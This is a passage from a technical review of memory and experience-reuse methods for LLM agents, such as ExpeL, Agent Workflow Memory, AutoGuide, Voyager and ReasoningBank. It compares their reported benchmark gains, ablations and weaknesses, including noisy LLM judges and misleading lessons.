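In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) store only successful runs, because an agent can copy these from start to finish. With a failed run, the agent would have to work out which steps were good.

ExpRAG's update rule adds every run to memory, but Wei and colleagues report results for a memory that mixes successes and failures as a separate experiment. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld was 59% in the main results and 25% with failures included. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was similar on ALFWorld (74% and 76%) but fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld.

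Ferraz and colleagues put successful and failed runs under separate headings in the prompt, which ought to help. They also tried giving an agent its own first attempt as an example for a second try. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, all of Ministral's first attempts failed, and when those were the only examples, all of its second attempts failed too. Adding the failed attempts to a bank of expert runs lowered success from 44.3% to 34.4%, but adding them to a bank made by a stronger model raised it from 44.3% to 55.7%, so there is no clear pattern. Failed attempts on their own clearly helped only after the model had been fine-tuned to use retrieved runs (60.7%, against 30.6% with an empty memory), which means it was no longer frozen. For a baseline with a frozen model, keeping only successful runs is the safer default.

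### Agents that build their own example banks

An agent that stores only successful runs has few examples at first if it rarely succeeds. Traj-Bootstrap, from Sarukkai and colleagues, starts with a few human-written examples (18 for ALFWorld) and adds each successful run on the training tasks to the bank. Before each decision, the agent retrieves the six most similar runs and sees a window of about five steps from each, centred on the step most like its current one.

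Their main control is the same agent with the same retrieval, but with a bank that never grows beyond the human examples. Any difference therefore comes from what is in the bank. The test tasks are separate from the training tasks. These are the ALFWorld results, on GPT-4o-mini unless the row names another model:

| Agent | Training tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0 | 73% |
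| Human examples only, best of two attempts | 0 | 87% |
| Human examples only, best of three attempts | 0 | 92% |
| Human examples only, GPT-4o | 0 | 88% |
| Own runs added | 100 | 84% |
| Own runs added | 3,500 | 89% |
| Own runs added and curated | 3,500 | 93% |

Giving the agent a bank of its own past runs helped about as much as upgrading to GPT-4o or allowing two to three attempts per task. Unlike retries, the bank doesn't require a way to check answers at test time, only during training. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, which involves querying databases.

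On all three benchmarks, most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the training tasks, so adding more past runs after that helped less. On ALFWorld, the first 100 training tasks produced 11 of the 16 points gained.

Quality is harder to pin down. Five banks built by the identical procedure gave noticeably different test scores, because an early success influences which later tasks the agent solves, and so which runs it stores. A paper that reports one self-built bank is reporting one draw from that spread. Sarukkai and colleagues exploit the variation by growing five banks in parallel and periodically replacing the worst with a copy of the best. They also score each stored run $\tau$ by

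$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)},$$

where $i$ ranges over the tasks for which the agent retrieved $\tau$, $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it did so, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not. For each training task they keep the successful run with the highest score.

$Q$ gives a run credit for easy tasks that the agent would have solved anyway, but it still seems to identify useful runs. Banks made from the highest-scoring runs beat banks made from the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every size. However, curation takes about five times as many model calls in training. It gained four points on ALFWorld, with a spread of three points between trials. With only 100 training tasks, the fully curated bank scored 81%, below the uncurated one.

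The human examples also mattered. On Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty bank improved steadily, but after 4,000 training tasks it still had not caught up with one that started with a handful of human examples.

### When copying helps and when it misleads

Examples help most when tasks repeat the same structure. Wei and colleagues found that the gain from ReMem, their more elaborate version of ExpRAG, rose with the similarity of the tasks within a dataset (correlations of 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Similarly, Synapse's retrieval added 1.4 points on new tasks from familiar websites, but only 0.2 on kinds of site that its memory didn't cover. ALFWorld has six task types and thousands of training tasks, so a large bank nearly always holds a run of the right type. Results from ALFWorld therefore probably overstate how well the method would do on more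 varied work.

Examples need to match the type of task as well as the environment. Ferraz and colleagues tested Ministral on ALFWorld tasks that involved heating, cooling or moving two objects. It solved 62.8% of them when given four examples from a bank of those same task types, but only 7.1% when the examples showed cleaning, examining or simply placing objects, even though the commands were the same.

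In the mug task, a search can pick the wrong example. Suppose the bank holds a successful run for *put a mug in coffeemachine*. That goal differs by one word from *put a clean mug in coffeemachine*, so their vectors will be very close, and copying the run step by step would repeat the original failure. On ALFWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues also match on the task's category, which separates cleaning tasks from plain placing tasks. The benchmark supplies this category, but a deployed agent would usually have to guess it.

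A stored run can have the right structure but the wrong details. Li and colleagues grouped their rewritten tasks by how much had changed since the stored run. The table shows the gain over using no memory, in percentage points.

| What changed | Whole run | Summary | Note for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9 | 18.2 | 29.6 |
| One detail | 19.3 | 15.6 | 28.6 |
| Two or three details, or one central constraint | 9.7 | 10.2 | 24.5 |
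| Four or more details, or both the target and the starting state | 2.2 | 5.3 | 20.1 |

Whole runs worked better than summaries only when little had changed. In the last group, agents that saw the whole run reused an outdated value, such as an old name or file path, on 46.9% of tasks. Agents given the note, which lists the values to look up again but leaves out the old ones, did so on 10.9%.

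## Extracting rules and routines from past runs (ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory)

Li and colleagues found with their rewritten tasks that stored runs help less once names, rooms or dates change. ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) try to avoid this by having a model read a set of runs and write down only what should carry over to new tasks. ExpeL produces a list of rules in plain English, and AWM produces short routines with blanks for the details.

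### How ExpeL builds its rules

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare their ExpeL agent to a student who works through practice problems, repeating them if necessary, and then takes the exam once.

In ExpeL, the agent first attempts a set of training tasks. When it fails one, it writes a reflection and tries again, up to three times, as in Reflexion. Every attempt goes into a pool, including the failures. If the agent fails a task and then solves it, the pool contains a failed and a successful run with the same goal and starting point.

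Next, a model extracts the rules, which the paper calls insights. The main experiments used GPT-4 for this step and the weaker GPT-3.5 for acting. GPT-4 receives the current list of rules and one batch of runs at a time. It first goes through the pairs, looking for the mistake in each failed run. It then goes through groups of successful runs from different tasks, eight at a time for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, looking for good habits they share. A task with only failed attempts has no pair, so under the published procedure it adds nothing to the list.

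After each batch, GPT-4 can make up to four changes, with at most one to any existing rule:

- **ADD** a rule that is very different from the others. It starts with a count of 2.
- **EDIT** a rule to improve it or make it more general, which raises its count by 1.
- **UPVOTE** a rule that the batch supports, which also raises its count by 1.
- **DOWNVOTE** a rule that contradicts or duplicates another, which lowers its count by 1.

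A rule with $u$ upvotes, $e$ edits and $d$ downvotes therefore has a count of $c = 2 + u + e - d$, and the program deletes the rule when $c$ reaches zero. Two downvotes in a row are enough to delete a new rule.

At test time the memory no longer changes, and the agent gets one attempt per task. Its prompt contains the whole rule list and the successful runs on the most similar tasks (two for ALFWorld, six for HotpotQA). These runs replace the fixed worked examples in the no-memory agent's prompt.

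### The mug rules over four updates

Suppose the agent failed the coffee-machine task, then washed the mug on its second attempt and succeeded. GPT-4 would process the failed and successful attempts as a pair, along with three more batches.

| Batch | Changes | Counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and successful runs, clean mug | ADD A: "If the goal asks for a clean object, wash it before placing it." ADD B: "Look for mugs on countertops." | A 2, B 2 |
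| Failed and successful runs, clean plate | UPVOTE A. ADD C: "Use a sink basin to clean objects." | A 3, B 2, C 2 |
| Failed and successful runs, hot potato | EDIT A: "If the goal asks for a clean, hot or cool object, change its state before placing it." DOWNVOTE C as a duplicate of A. | A 4, B 2, C 1 |
| Eight successful runs | UPVOTE A. EDIT B: "Look for an object where people usually keep it." DOWNVOTE C. | A 5, B 3, C deleted |

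The list is now more general, but no rule mentions the sink any more. The agent has to learn about the sink from a retrieved run or work it out for itself. Real lists can also keep overlapping rules. The 20 ALFWorld rules printed in the paper include one about cooling things in a fridge or freezer, and another about heating them in a microwave or cooling them in a fridge.

The counts record how often GPT-4 agreed with a rule, not whether the rule helped. ExpeL never compares the agent's results with and without a given rule. The prompt reserves downvotes for rules that conflict with or repeat other rules, so a false rule that does neither could stay on the list indefinitely.

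### What ExpeL gained

These results come from 2023 models on 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 WebShop tasks. The agent learned on half of each set and was tested on the other half, then the halves were swapped. The first two columns are success rates in percent, and the last is WebShop's 0-to-1 score for how well the purchase matched the request.

| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop score |
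|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28 | 40 | 0.665 |
| Rules only | 36 | 50 | 0.675 |
| Retrieved runs only | 31 | 55 | 0.670 |
| Rules and retrieved runs | 39 | 59 | 0.701 |

Rules helped more on HotpotQA's questions, and retrieved runs helped more on ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agent needs exact commands. Using both gave the best score on every benchmark, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues call synergy. But the combination solved only three more HotpotQA questions and six more ALFWorld tasks than the better single component. With one attempt per task, ExpeL roughly matched Reflexion after three retries on HotpotQA (39% against 40%) and beat it on ALFWorld (59% against 54%), but Reflexion did better on WebShop.

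The ALFWorld results vary a lot by task type. On cleaning tasks, which include the mug task, success was 61% without memory, 87% with rules only, and 74% with retrieved runs, whether or not the agent also had the rules. Adding retrieved runs to the rules seems to have cancelled part of the gain from the rules. On heating tasks, rules made little difference (12%, against 13% without memory), while retrieved runs raised success to 43%. Each type has only about 22 tasks on average, so a few tasks could account for some of these differences.

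The benefit of ExpeL's rules depended largely on who wrote them. When GPT-3.5 both wrote and followed the rules, ExpeL scored 32% on HotpotQA, and its gain over no memory shrank from 11 points to 4. These are the figures to use when comparing ExpeL with a baseline that uses one model throughout. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes also gave 32%. Extracting rules from Reflexion's reflections as well lowered the score to 29%, perhaps because some of the reflections were wrong.

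One influential HotpotQA rule was that, after several failed searches, the answer might be in the text already found. Agents with this rule made an educated guess, whereas the no-memory agent often answered "Unknown". HotpotQA gives no credit for "Unknown" and doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can only raise the score, though a user might prefer "Unknown" to a guess.

A second set of ablations changed which runs the agent retrieved on ALFWorld. The success rate was 59% with runs from similar tasks, 48.5% with runs that matched the agent's latest reasoning step, and 42.5% with random successful runs. Random runs were barely better than no memory, so the improvement came mainly from retrieving relevant runs.

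ExpeL tested transfer by applying its HotpotQA rules to FEVER, where an agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4 saw a few FEVER examples and rewrote the rules as a short paragraph of advice. With this advice, the agent scored 70%, against 63% without memory. When GPT-4 rewrote the rules without the FEVER examples, the agent scored only 65%. ExpeL did not test advice written from the FEVER examples alone, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger model advising a weaker one rather than from past experience.

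The rule list also lengthens every prompt. On ALFWorld, a run used about 2,050 tokens without memory and 2,860 with ExpeL. On HotpotQA, the figure rose from 1,320 to 4,310. Later researchers tampered with the rules to test whether the agent acts on all this text.

### How Agent Workflow Memory builds routines

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao et al., 2024) stores the steps themselves for reuse in other tasks. Each workflow has a short description of its purpose and a series of steps. Each step contains a sentence on the current state of the page, the reasoning for the next move, and the action as a line of code.

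A model writes the workflows. Its prompt contains tasks with the actions that solved them, and instructions to find recurring sequences of actions. Each workflow must have at least two steps, and workflows should not overlap. Workflows cover parts of tasks. For example, the model should extract the product search from "buy dry cat food and deliver it to my address", since many other tasks need a search too.

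The model also replaces details that change between tasks with named variables, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". In the mug task, a workflow might look like this (the wording is invented):

> **Clean an object**
> - The object is at {location}. I need to hold it before I can wash it. `take {object} from {location}`
> - I am holding the object and need a sink. `go to {sinkbasin}`
> - I am at the sink. `clean {object} with {sinkbasin}`

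This workflow would also work for plates and in other kitchens, but it doesn't cover when to wash an object, so the agent still has to notice the word "clean" in the goal.

Specific values are not always replaced with variables. One published workflow for finding the distance between two places on a map site has variables for the places and the mode of transport, but it keeps the numbers 158 and 163 for the boxes where the agent types the places. Those numbers may no longer match the boxes if the page changes.

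AWM has two modes, and in both it keeps a separate set of workflows for each website:

- **Offline.** The model reads all the training examples for a website in one prompt and writes a set of workflows.
- **Online.** After each test task, an LLM judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the verdict is yes, the model turns the run into one or more workflows and adds them to the memory for the next task.

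Neither mode uses votes or deletes anything. All the workflows for the site go into the prompt, which is practical because there were only about seven per site.

### What Agent Workflow Memory gained

WebArena has no training set, so AWM ran online there, with GPT-4. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Agent | All 812 tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| No workflows, same page format | 15.0 | 20.5 |
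| 14 workflows written by human experts | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| AWM | 35.5 | 33.2 |

The main result in Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) is a 51% relative improvement over the best published agent without site-specific help, which scored 23.5%. That agent also saw the raw code of each page, so the agent with the same page format as AWM is a closer control, and AWM scored 20.5 points higher than it did. AWM also needed fewer steps per task, 5.9 against 7.9.

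WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow from one task may fit several near-copies. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran AWM on 197 tasks, one from each template. AWM still gained 12.7 points, less than on the full benchmark, so workflows do carry over between different tasks. The near-copies probably account for part of the full result, though the shorter stream also gave AWM fewer chances to learn. On the map site, most of the improvement came within about 40 tasks.

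On WebArena, filtered past runs worked about as well as workflows that a model had abstracted into sub-tasks with variables. A rule-based variant, which used no model to write workflows, kept one past run for each distinct sequence of actions and for each task template. It deleted steps with malformed arguments and left specific names and values in place. This variant scored 35.6%, while the model-written workflows scored 35.5% with slightly fewer steps. However, the rule-based variant had access to the task templates, which a deployed agent would lack.

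On Mind2Web, which scores each step against a recorded human action, abstraction did help a little, with 45.1% of steps correct using model-written workflows and 43.4% using rule-based ones. This table shows the percentage of correct steps with GPT-4 on three kinds of test.

| Agent | New tasks, familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, without memory | 36.2 | 30.1 | 18.6 |
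| AWM offline | 45.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| AWM online | 43.6 | 33.9 | 35.5 |

These gains rarely led to finished tasks. AWM got every step right on at most 4.8% of tasks, compared with 2.0% for MindAct. Workflows helped the agent select the right element on the page but made its choice of action slightly worse, perhaps because it followed workflows when it should have deviated from them.

AWM's seemingly large gain on new domains is hard to attribute to learned routines. For that test, the offline version of AWM gave the agent random workflows from other domains, and its score still rose by 14 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the borrowed workflows were similar enough in their mechanics to help. AWM also builds on Synapse's prompt format, which differs from MindAct's, and most of Synapse's own gain came from format. The fairer comparison is with Synapse on familiar sites, where, with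 GPT-3.5, AWM got 34.6% of steps right and Synapse got 30.6%.

Combining offline and online workflows did not add their gains together. The combined version usually scored between the two, or slightly below both.

### Guidelines for a particular state (AutoGuide)

ExpeL gives the agent every rule at every step. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim et al., 2024) instead attaches each rule to the situation where it applies. It also starts from a failed and a successful run of the same task. It finds the first step where the two runs diverge, and a model describes the agent's state at that point and writes a guideline for it. In the mug example, the runs diverge after the agent picks up the mug, when it goes to the coffee machine in one run and to the sink in the other. The state might be "holding an object that the goal requires to be clean", and the guideline "go to the sink basin and clean it before doing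 anything else".

At test time, a model describes the agent's current state at every step and looks for a matching entry. If the entry contains more than a few guidelines, the model picks the most relevant. This keeps the prompt short, but each action needs at least one extra model call.

Fu and colleagues compared this with ExpeL's rules, without ExpeL's retrieved runs. The table shows success rates in percent.

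| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.5 | 30 | 8.0 |
| ExpeL's rules, all shown | 59.0 | 35 | 21.8 |
| AutoGuide | 79.1 | 46 | 47.1 |

On ALFWorld, the ExpeL agent used the rules printed in the original paper, while AutoGuide wrote its own from 100 training tasks. The rules therefore differed in content as well as in when the agent saw them. An ablation on WebShop better separates the effects of AutoGuide's parts. Success was 36% with state descriptions alone, 37% with guidelines alone, and 46% with both. Success peaked at 47% with three guidelines per step and fell to 43% with five.

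### Skills as code (Voyager)

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) went further and stored programs. Its agent plays Minecraft through JavaScript functions, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes the function, the game runs it, and any errors or messages go back to GPT-4 for another try, up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call then checks whether the task is complete, and only functions that pass enter the library.

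The system indexes each function by an embedding of its description. For a new task, a model drafts a plan, and the system retrieves the five functions whose descriptions are closest to that plan and the latest feedback. New functions can call old ones, so complicated skills can build on simple ones.

Voyager made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, an earlier agent. Du credits the skill library with this speedup and applies it to milestones in general, but Voyager without the library took 7 rounds of prompting to make the same tool, against 6 with it. Without the library, Voyager was slightly faster at making stone tools (9 rounds against 11) and slower at making iron tools (29 against 21).

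The library helped more when the agent had to start again in a new world with tasks it had not seen. It cut the average number of rounds needed to make a golden sword from 30 to 18, and a compass from 26 to 18. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at four such tasks, but succeeded on four of 12 after the researchers gave it Voyager's library. Each average comes from three runs or fewer.

### Choosing between a rule, a workflow and code

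A rule can contain conditions, reasons and warnings, such as "Don't search the same cupboard twice", which has no equivalent as a sequence of actions. But the agent still has to work out the commands from a rule, which may be why ExpeL's rules didn't help with heating tasks. A workflow supplies the commands and their order, and the agent can still adapt each step to what it sees. Code can also contain loops and branches, so a single function could search every cupboard until it finds a mug.

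However, workflows written as code can be too rigid. Agent Workflow Memory also tested workflows as functions that the agent could call, but the agent called them in only 18.5% of tasks, and the share of correct steps rose by just 1.3 points. In flight booking, for example, the site lists nearby airports after the agent types "New York", but a function that runs a preset sequence of actions doesn't let the agent see the list and choose from it. The text version leaves that choice blank, so the agent can make it after seeing the options.

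Code is the easiest to check, because a program can run it and report errors. But a function can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, such as putting a dirty mug in the coffee machine, so Voyager's last check depends on a model's judgement. Removing that check cut the number of different items the agent found by 73%. AWM could test a workflow by replaying it in the same environment, but it relies instead on the verdict about the original run.

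A plain-English rule can't be run like code, so the only direct way to check it is to compare it with the evidence. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the task's rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent may blame the order of its steps and save the advice to reorder them and retry. Human annotators found that 22% of lessons endorsed a mistake of this kind when the agent that did the task also wrote and stored the lesson. The rate was 5% when a different model wrote lessons from four runs of the task and both models that had produced the runs had to approve each lesson. The two reviewing models also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

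Rules can transfer the furthest from the tasks they were learned on. ExpeL's rules transferred from question answering to fact checking, and AutoGuide's guidelines from WebShop doubled success on WebArena's shopping tasks, from 10.2% to 20.4%. In both cases, a model first adapted the text to the new setting. Voyager's functions worked in a new Minecraft world and for another agent, but only because the same game commands were available. They would be useless outside Minecraft, while a rule such as "gather the materials before you start" might still apply.

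## Learning strategies without an answer key (ReasoningBank)

ExpeL learns most from tasks that the agent first fails and then solves, so it needs training tasks, retries and a reliable success signal. AWM's online mode needs only an LLM judge, but it discards every run that the judge marks as a failure. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) also uses an LLM judge, but it learns from failures as well as successes. It is designed for an agent that meets tasks one at a time, attempts each once and never sees an answer key.

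### The procedure

The memory starts empty, so the first task gets no help. Each entry holds one past task, its trajectory and up to three short pieces of advice, which Ouyang and colleagues call memory items. For every new task, the system goes through five steps:

1. **Retrieve.** Embedding retrieval picks the earlier task whose text is closest to the new one. The default is $k = 1$, where $k$ counts past tasks, so the agent can still receive three items.
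2. **Act.** It adds the titles and contents of those items to the system instruction, the standing part of the prompt that describes the agent's role. The agent has to discuss at each step whether it wants to use each item, and then act.
3. **Judge.** The same model, now acting as the judge, receives the task, the agent's steps, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer. It replies "success" or "failure".
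4. **Extract.** The same model writes up to three items from the run. After a success, it has to explain why the run worked. After a failure, it has to work out the cause first and then write a lesson or a way to prevent the failure.
5. **Consolidate.** The system appends the new entry to the memory. It doesn't merge, edit or delete anything.

Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of content. In *ReasoningBank*, Google's post about the method, Yan and Lee (2026) compare a routine with a lesson from a failure. The routine might tell the agent to click the "Load More" button, while the lesson might tell it to check which page it is on first, so that it doesn't get stuck in endless scrolling.

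The published ReasoningBank prompts differ somewhat from those in the released code, according to a comparison in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). The published version calls for generalizable insights and forbids naming specific websites. The released version gives concrete procedures priority over abstract principles and requires each item's description to state when to use the item and when not to. Anyone who runs ReasoningBank as a baseline should state which version they used.

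For the failed coffee-machine run, the released format might produce this item (the wording is invented):

> **Title:** Check the required state before placing an object
>
> **Description:** Use when the goal asks for an object in a certain state, such as clean or hot.
>
> **Content:** Compare the goal with the actions taken so far, and make any missing state change before placing the object. If a valid placement does not end the task, look for a missed condition instead of repeating the placement.

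This is good advice, but like a Reflexion reflection on the same run, it is a guess, and ReasoningBank stores it without testing it.

The item would also help with more tasks than the search is likely to retrieve it for. It would help with heating a potato, for example, but the search will probably match a potato task to an earlier potato task. An independent review of the released code, also titled *ReasoningBank*, reports that the search has no minimum similarity, so the closest past task goes into the prompt even if it has little to do with the new one.

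### Results on WebArena, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified

Ouyang and colleagues ran the method on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. Each cell shows the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of steps per task.

| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.5 / 9.7 | 46.7 / 8.8 | 41.7 / 8.0 |
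| Synapse | 42.1 / 9.2 | 47.7 / 8.5 | 42.6 / 7.9 |
| AWM | 44.1 / 9.0 | 47.6 / 8.7 | 40.8 / 8.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 / 8.3 | 53.9 / 7.4 | 46.3 / 7.3 |

The gains over no memory are 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points, or about 57, 49 and 31 tasks. In one published example, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the most recent date. With memory, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

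For the Synapse and AWM rows, Ouyang and colleagues used the same retrieval and consolidation as ReasoningBank, so the methods differ only in the text they store. This is a good way to compare kinds of text, but AWM as published puts every workflow for a site into the prompt. The AWM row is therefore little evidence of how well the original would have done.

ReasoningBank also claims better transfer on tasks that span several websites, with an average gain of 4.6 points over the strongest baseline. There are only 29 such tasks, so the gain is four extra successes across the three models combined.

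The scores also seem to come from a single pass through the tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged three passes with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a gain of 2.0 points instead of 7.2. They also used the full benchmark and a different agent program.

ReasoningBank used about 53,100 tokens per task, fewer than Synapse (58,500) and AWM (59,400) but more than the agent without memory (50,800). The judge and the extraction step added about 3,700 tokens, but the agent offset some of that by finishing in fewer steps. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rates, ReasoningBank used roughly 109,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 126,000 for the agent without memory.

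Most of the saved steps came from successful runs. On the shopping site, successful runs fell from an average of 6.8 steps to 4.7, and failed runs from 8.7 to 7.3. On GitLab, successful runs fell from 8.6 to 7.6 and failed runs from 15.7 to 15.5. The agent with memory solved a different set of tasks, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the agent wasn't just giving up sooner.

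On Mind2Web, the gains were smaller. The table shows the percentage of correct steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Agent | New tasks, familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.3 / 44.4 | 31.7 / 34.8 | 31.9 / 35.0 |
| Synapse | 41.2 / 44.7 | 32.1 / 35.0 | 32.4 / 35.6 |
| AWM | 41.0 / 44.4 | 31.7 / 34.8 | 30.1 / 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 44.9 / 45.6 | 33.9 / 36.9 | 36.6 / 38.1 |

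As in AWM's own experiments, the agent rarely got every step of a task right. At best, it did so in 5.1% of tasks, compared with 3.5% without memory.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes bugs by running shell commands. Ouyang and colleagues left AWM out here because free-form commands make it hard to extract fixed routines. Each cell shows the percentage of issues resolved and the average number of steps.

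| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.2 / 30.3 | 54.0 / 21.1 |
| Synapse | 35.4 / 30.7 | 53.4 / 21.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 38.8 / 27.5 | 57.4 / 19.8 |

The gains are 23 and 17 more issues solved out of 500. Though they look small, they are interesting because bug fixes from different projects share few exact steps, and stored runs gave almost no improvement here.

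### Which parts matter

The ablations all use Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's shopping site, which has 187 tasks, so a difference of two or three percentage points is only about four to six tasks. The no-memory agent scored 39.0%.

To find out whether failures help, Ouyang and colleagues built each memory with and without them.

| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
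| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Learning from failures added 3.2 points to ReasoningBank's score, or six tasks. Although learning from failures is the method's main selling point, successes alone accounted for 7.5 of its 10.7-point gain on this site. The AWM result makes sense, since a workflow copied from a failed run doesn't work.

Retrieving items from more past tasks lowered the success rate, from 49.7% with one task to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra items conflict or add noise. Evo-Memory sets $k$ to 4 for every method by default, and ReasoningBank would lose about half of its gain on this site if it were run as a baseline with that setting.

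A smaller model also benefited. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, went from 17.1% without memory to 24.1% with ReasoningBank. AWM reached 21.4% and Synapse 16.0%.

Ouyang and colleagues did not ablate the consolidation step, which they deliberately kept simple so that any gain would come from the content of the items. In their case study, the advice about finding a user's information progressed from following page links to cross-checking the requirements of the task. But the system never edits an item, so the progress came from adding more sophisticated items. The early ones are still in the store, and the search can still return them.

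Accumulating memories may eventually hurt an agent's performance. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) let ReasoningBank collect memories from up to 200 tasks and tested it on separate tasks along the way. Its score rose and then fell. They also wrote look-alike tasks, where an old lesson seems to apply but is wrong. For example, a lesson from a database query for people "at least" 18 would be wrong for one that asks for people "strictly above" 18. ReasoningBank retrieved guidance on 88.2% of these tasks and solved 36.4%, and its memory made it do worse on 27.6%. Pu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and set up the baseline themselves, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the pattern.

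### How far to trust the judge

On the shopping site, the judge's verdict matched the benchmark's 72.7% of the time, so about 51 of 187 runs got the wrong label and went to the wrong extraction prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the judge with a simulated one. They randomly flipped some of the true labels to set its accuracy anywhere from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. Success rates were about the same between 70% and 90% accuracy, and highest with perfect labels. Yan and Lee conclude that the judge doesn't need to be perfectly accurate. One possible reason is that much of what an item contains is true whatever the outcome. For example, the location of a customer's order history is worth noting down even after a failed run.

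However, random flips are a mild kind of error. A real judge is more likely to pass a wrong run that looks right, and it will repeat the mistake on similar runs. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found this pattern when a model grades its own memories. Wrong entries scored too high, and the agent reinforced the errors by relying on these entries. Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors still correlated with the original errors, and neither a judge from a different model family nor a panel of judges solved the problem.

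Asadolahi and colleagues tested a different memory agent, which stores a score with each past answer, on BIRD, a benchmark where the model writes database queries. With self-graded memory, the agent scored 54.0%, only slightly above the 52.4% it scored without memory. Lowering the scores of overrated entries, without using the answer key, raised the result to 56.9%. They don't dispute ReasoningBank's gains. They think self-grading works where answers that look right usually are right, which could be truer of web navigation than of database queries.

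If the judge marks the failed mug run as a success, the model gets the success prompt and has to explain why the run worked. It may write that the agent should take an object straight to its destination, and this memory item would look the same as a sound one.

Even a perfect judge can't fix a different problem, which is luck. An agent can make the right choice and still fail, for instance because a server was down for a moment. Nakayashiki tested what ReasoningBank's failure prompt does with such a run, in 256 invented scenarios with 11 current models:

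1. Two tools do the same job, and a log of hundreds of past runs shows that one is clearly more reliable.
2. In the previous run, the agent chose the more reliable tool, and it failed with a temporary error.
3. The model writes a lesson from that run with ReasoningBank's prompt, lightly adapted to the setting.
4. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chooses a tool for the next run.

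The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place, although the log and the failure were the same in both cases. The effect was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, switching tools is easier to defend, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is broken.

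Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The opposite kind of luck, where the worse tool happened to succeed, had almost no effect.

Nakayashiki suggests that the model finds a mistake because the failure prompt presupposes one. The results of changing the prompt fit this explanation. The rate fell to 7.5% when the prompt also told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, and to 3.1% with a single prompt for both outcomes that let the model write that nothing needs to change. The experiment covers one lesson that a model reads once, so it can't show how often this happens in a real stream of tasks. The single prompt is easy to adopt, but it might also make the model slower to notice a tool that really has broken.

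Ye and colleagues found the judge's verdicts too noisy, so they supplied the true outcomes in their reruns instead. The released WebArena code seems to allow either source. A paper that uses ReasoningBank as a baseline should therefore state where the labels came from, because true labels give the method an answer key it is meant to work without.

### Several runs per task (MaTTS)

Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a problem when the model is used, for example by generating several answers and choosing one. Most such methods discard the unused attempts. Ouyang and colleagues' memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS) uses them to create better memory items. MaTTS has two forms, and its scaling factor $k$ is the amount of extra work per task, which is separate from the $k$ used in retrieval.

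In **parallel** scaling, the agent attempts the same task $k$ times with the same retrieved items. A model then reads all the trajectories together, looks for what the successful runs have in common and what went wrong in the others, and writes up to five items. Suppose the agent attempts the mug task five times and washes the mug in two of them. Only those two runs end, so the model can see that washing is the difference and no longer has to guess. ExpeL gets a similar contrast by pairing failed and successful runs.

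In **sequential** scaling, the agent finishes a run and then receives an instruction to re-examine it, checking whether it used the right page elements and answered the question. It can correct itself and continue. Each later check uses the instruction "Let's check again", up to $k$ refinement steps in total. Memory extraction also uses the notes the agent writes along the way, since they may contain corrections missing from the final answer.

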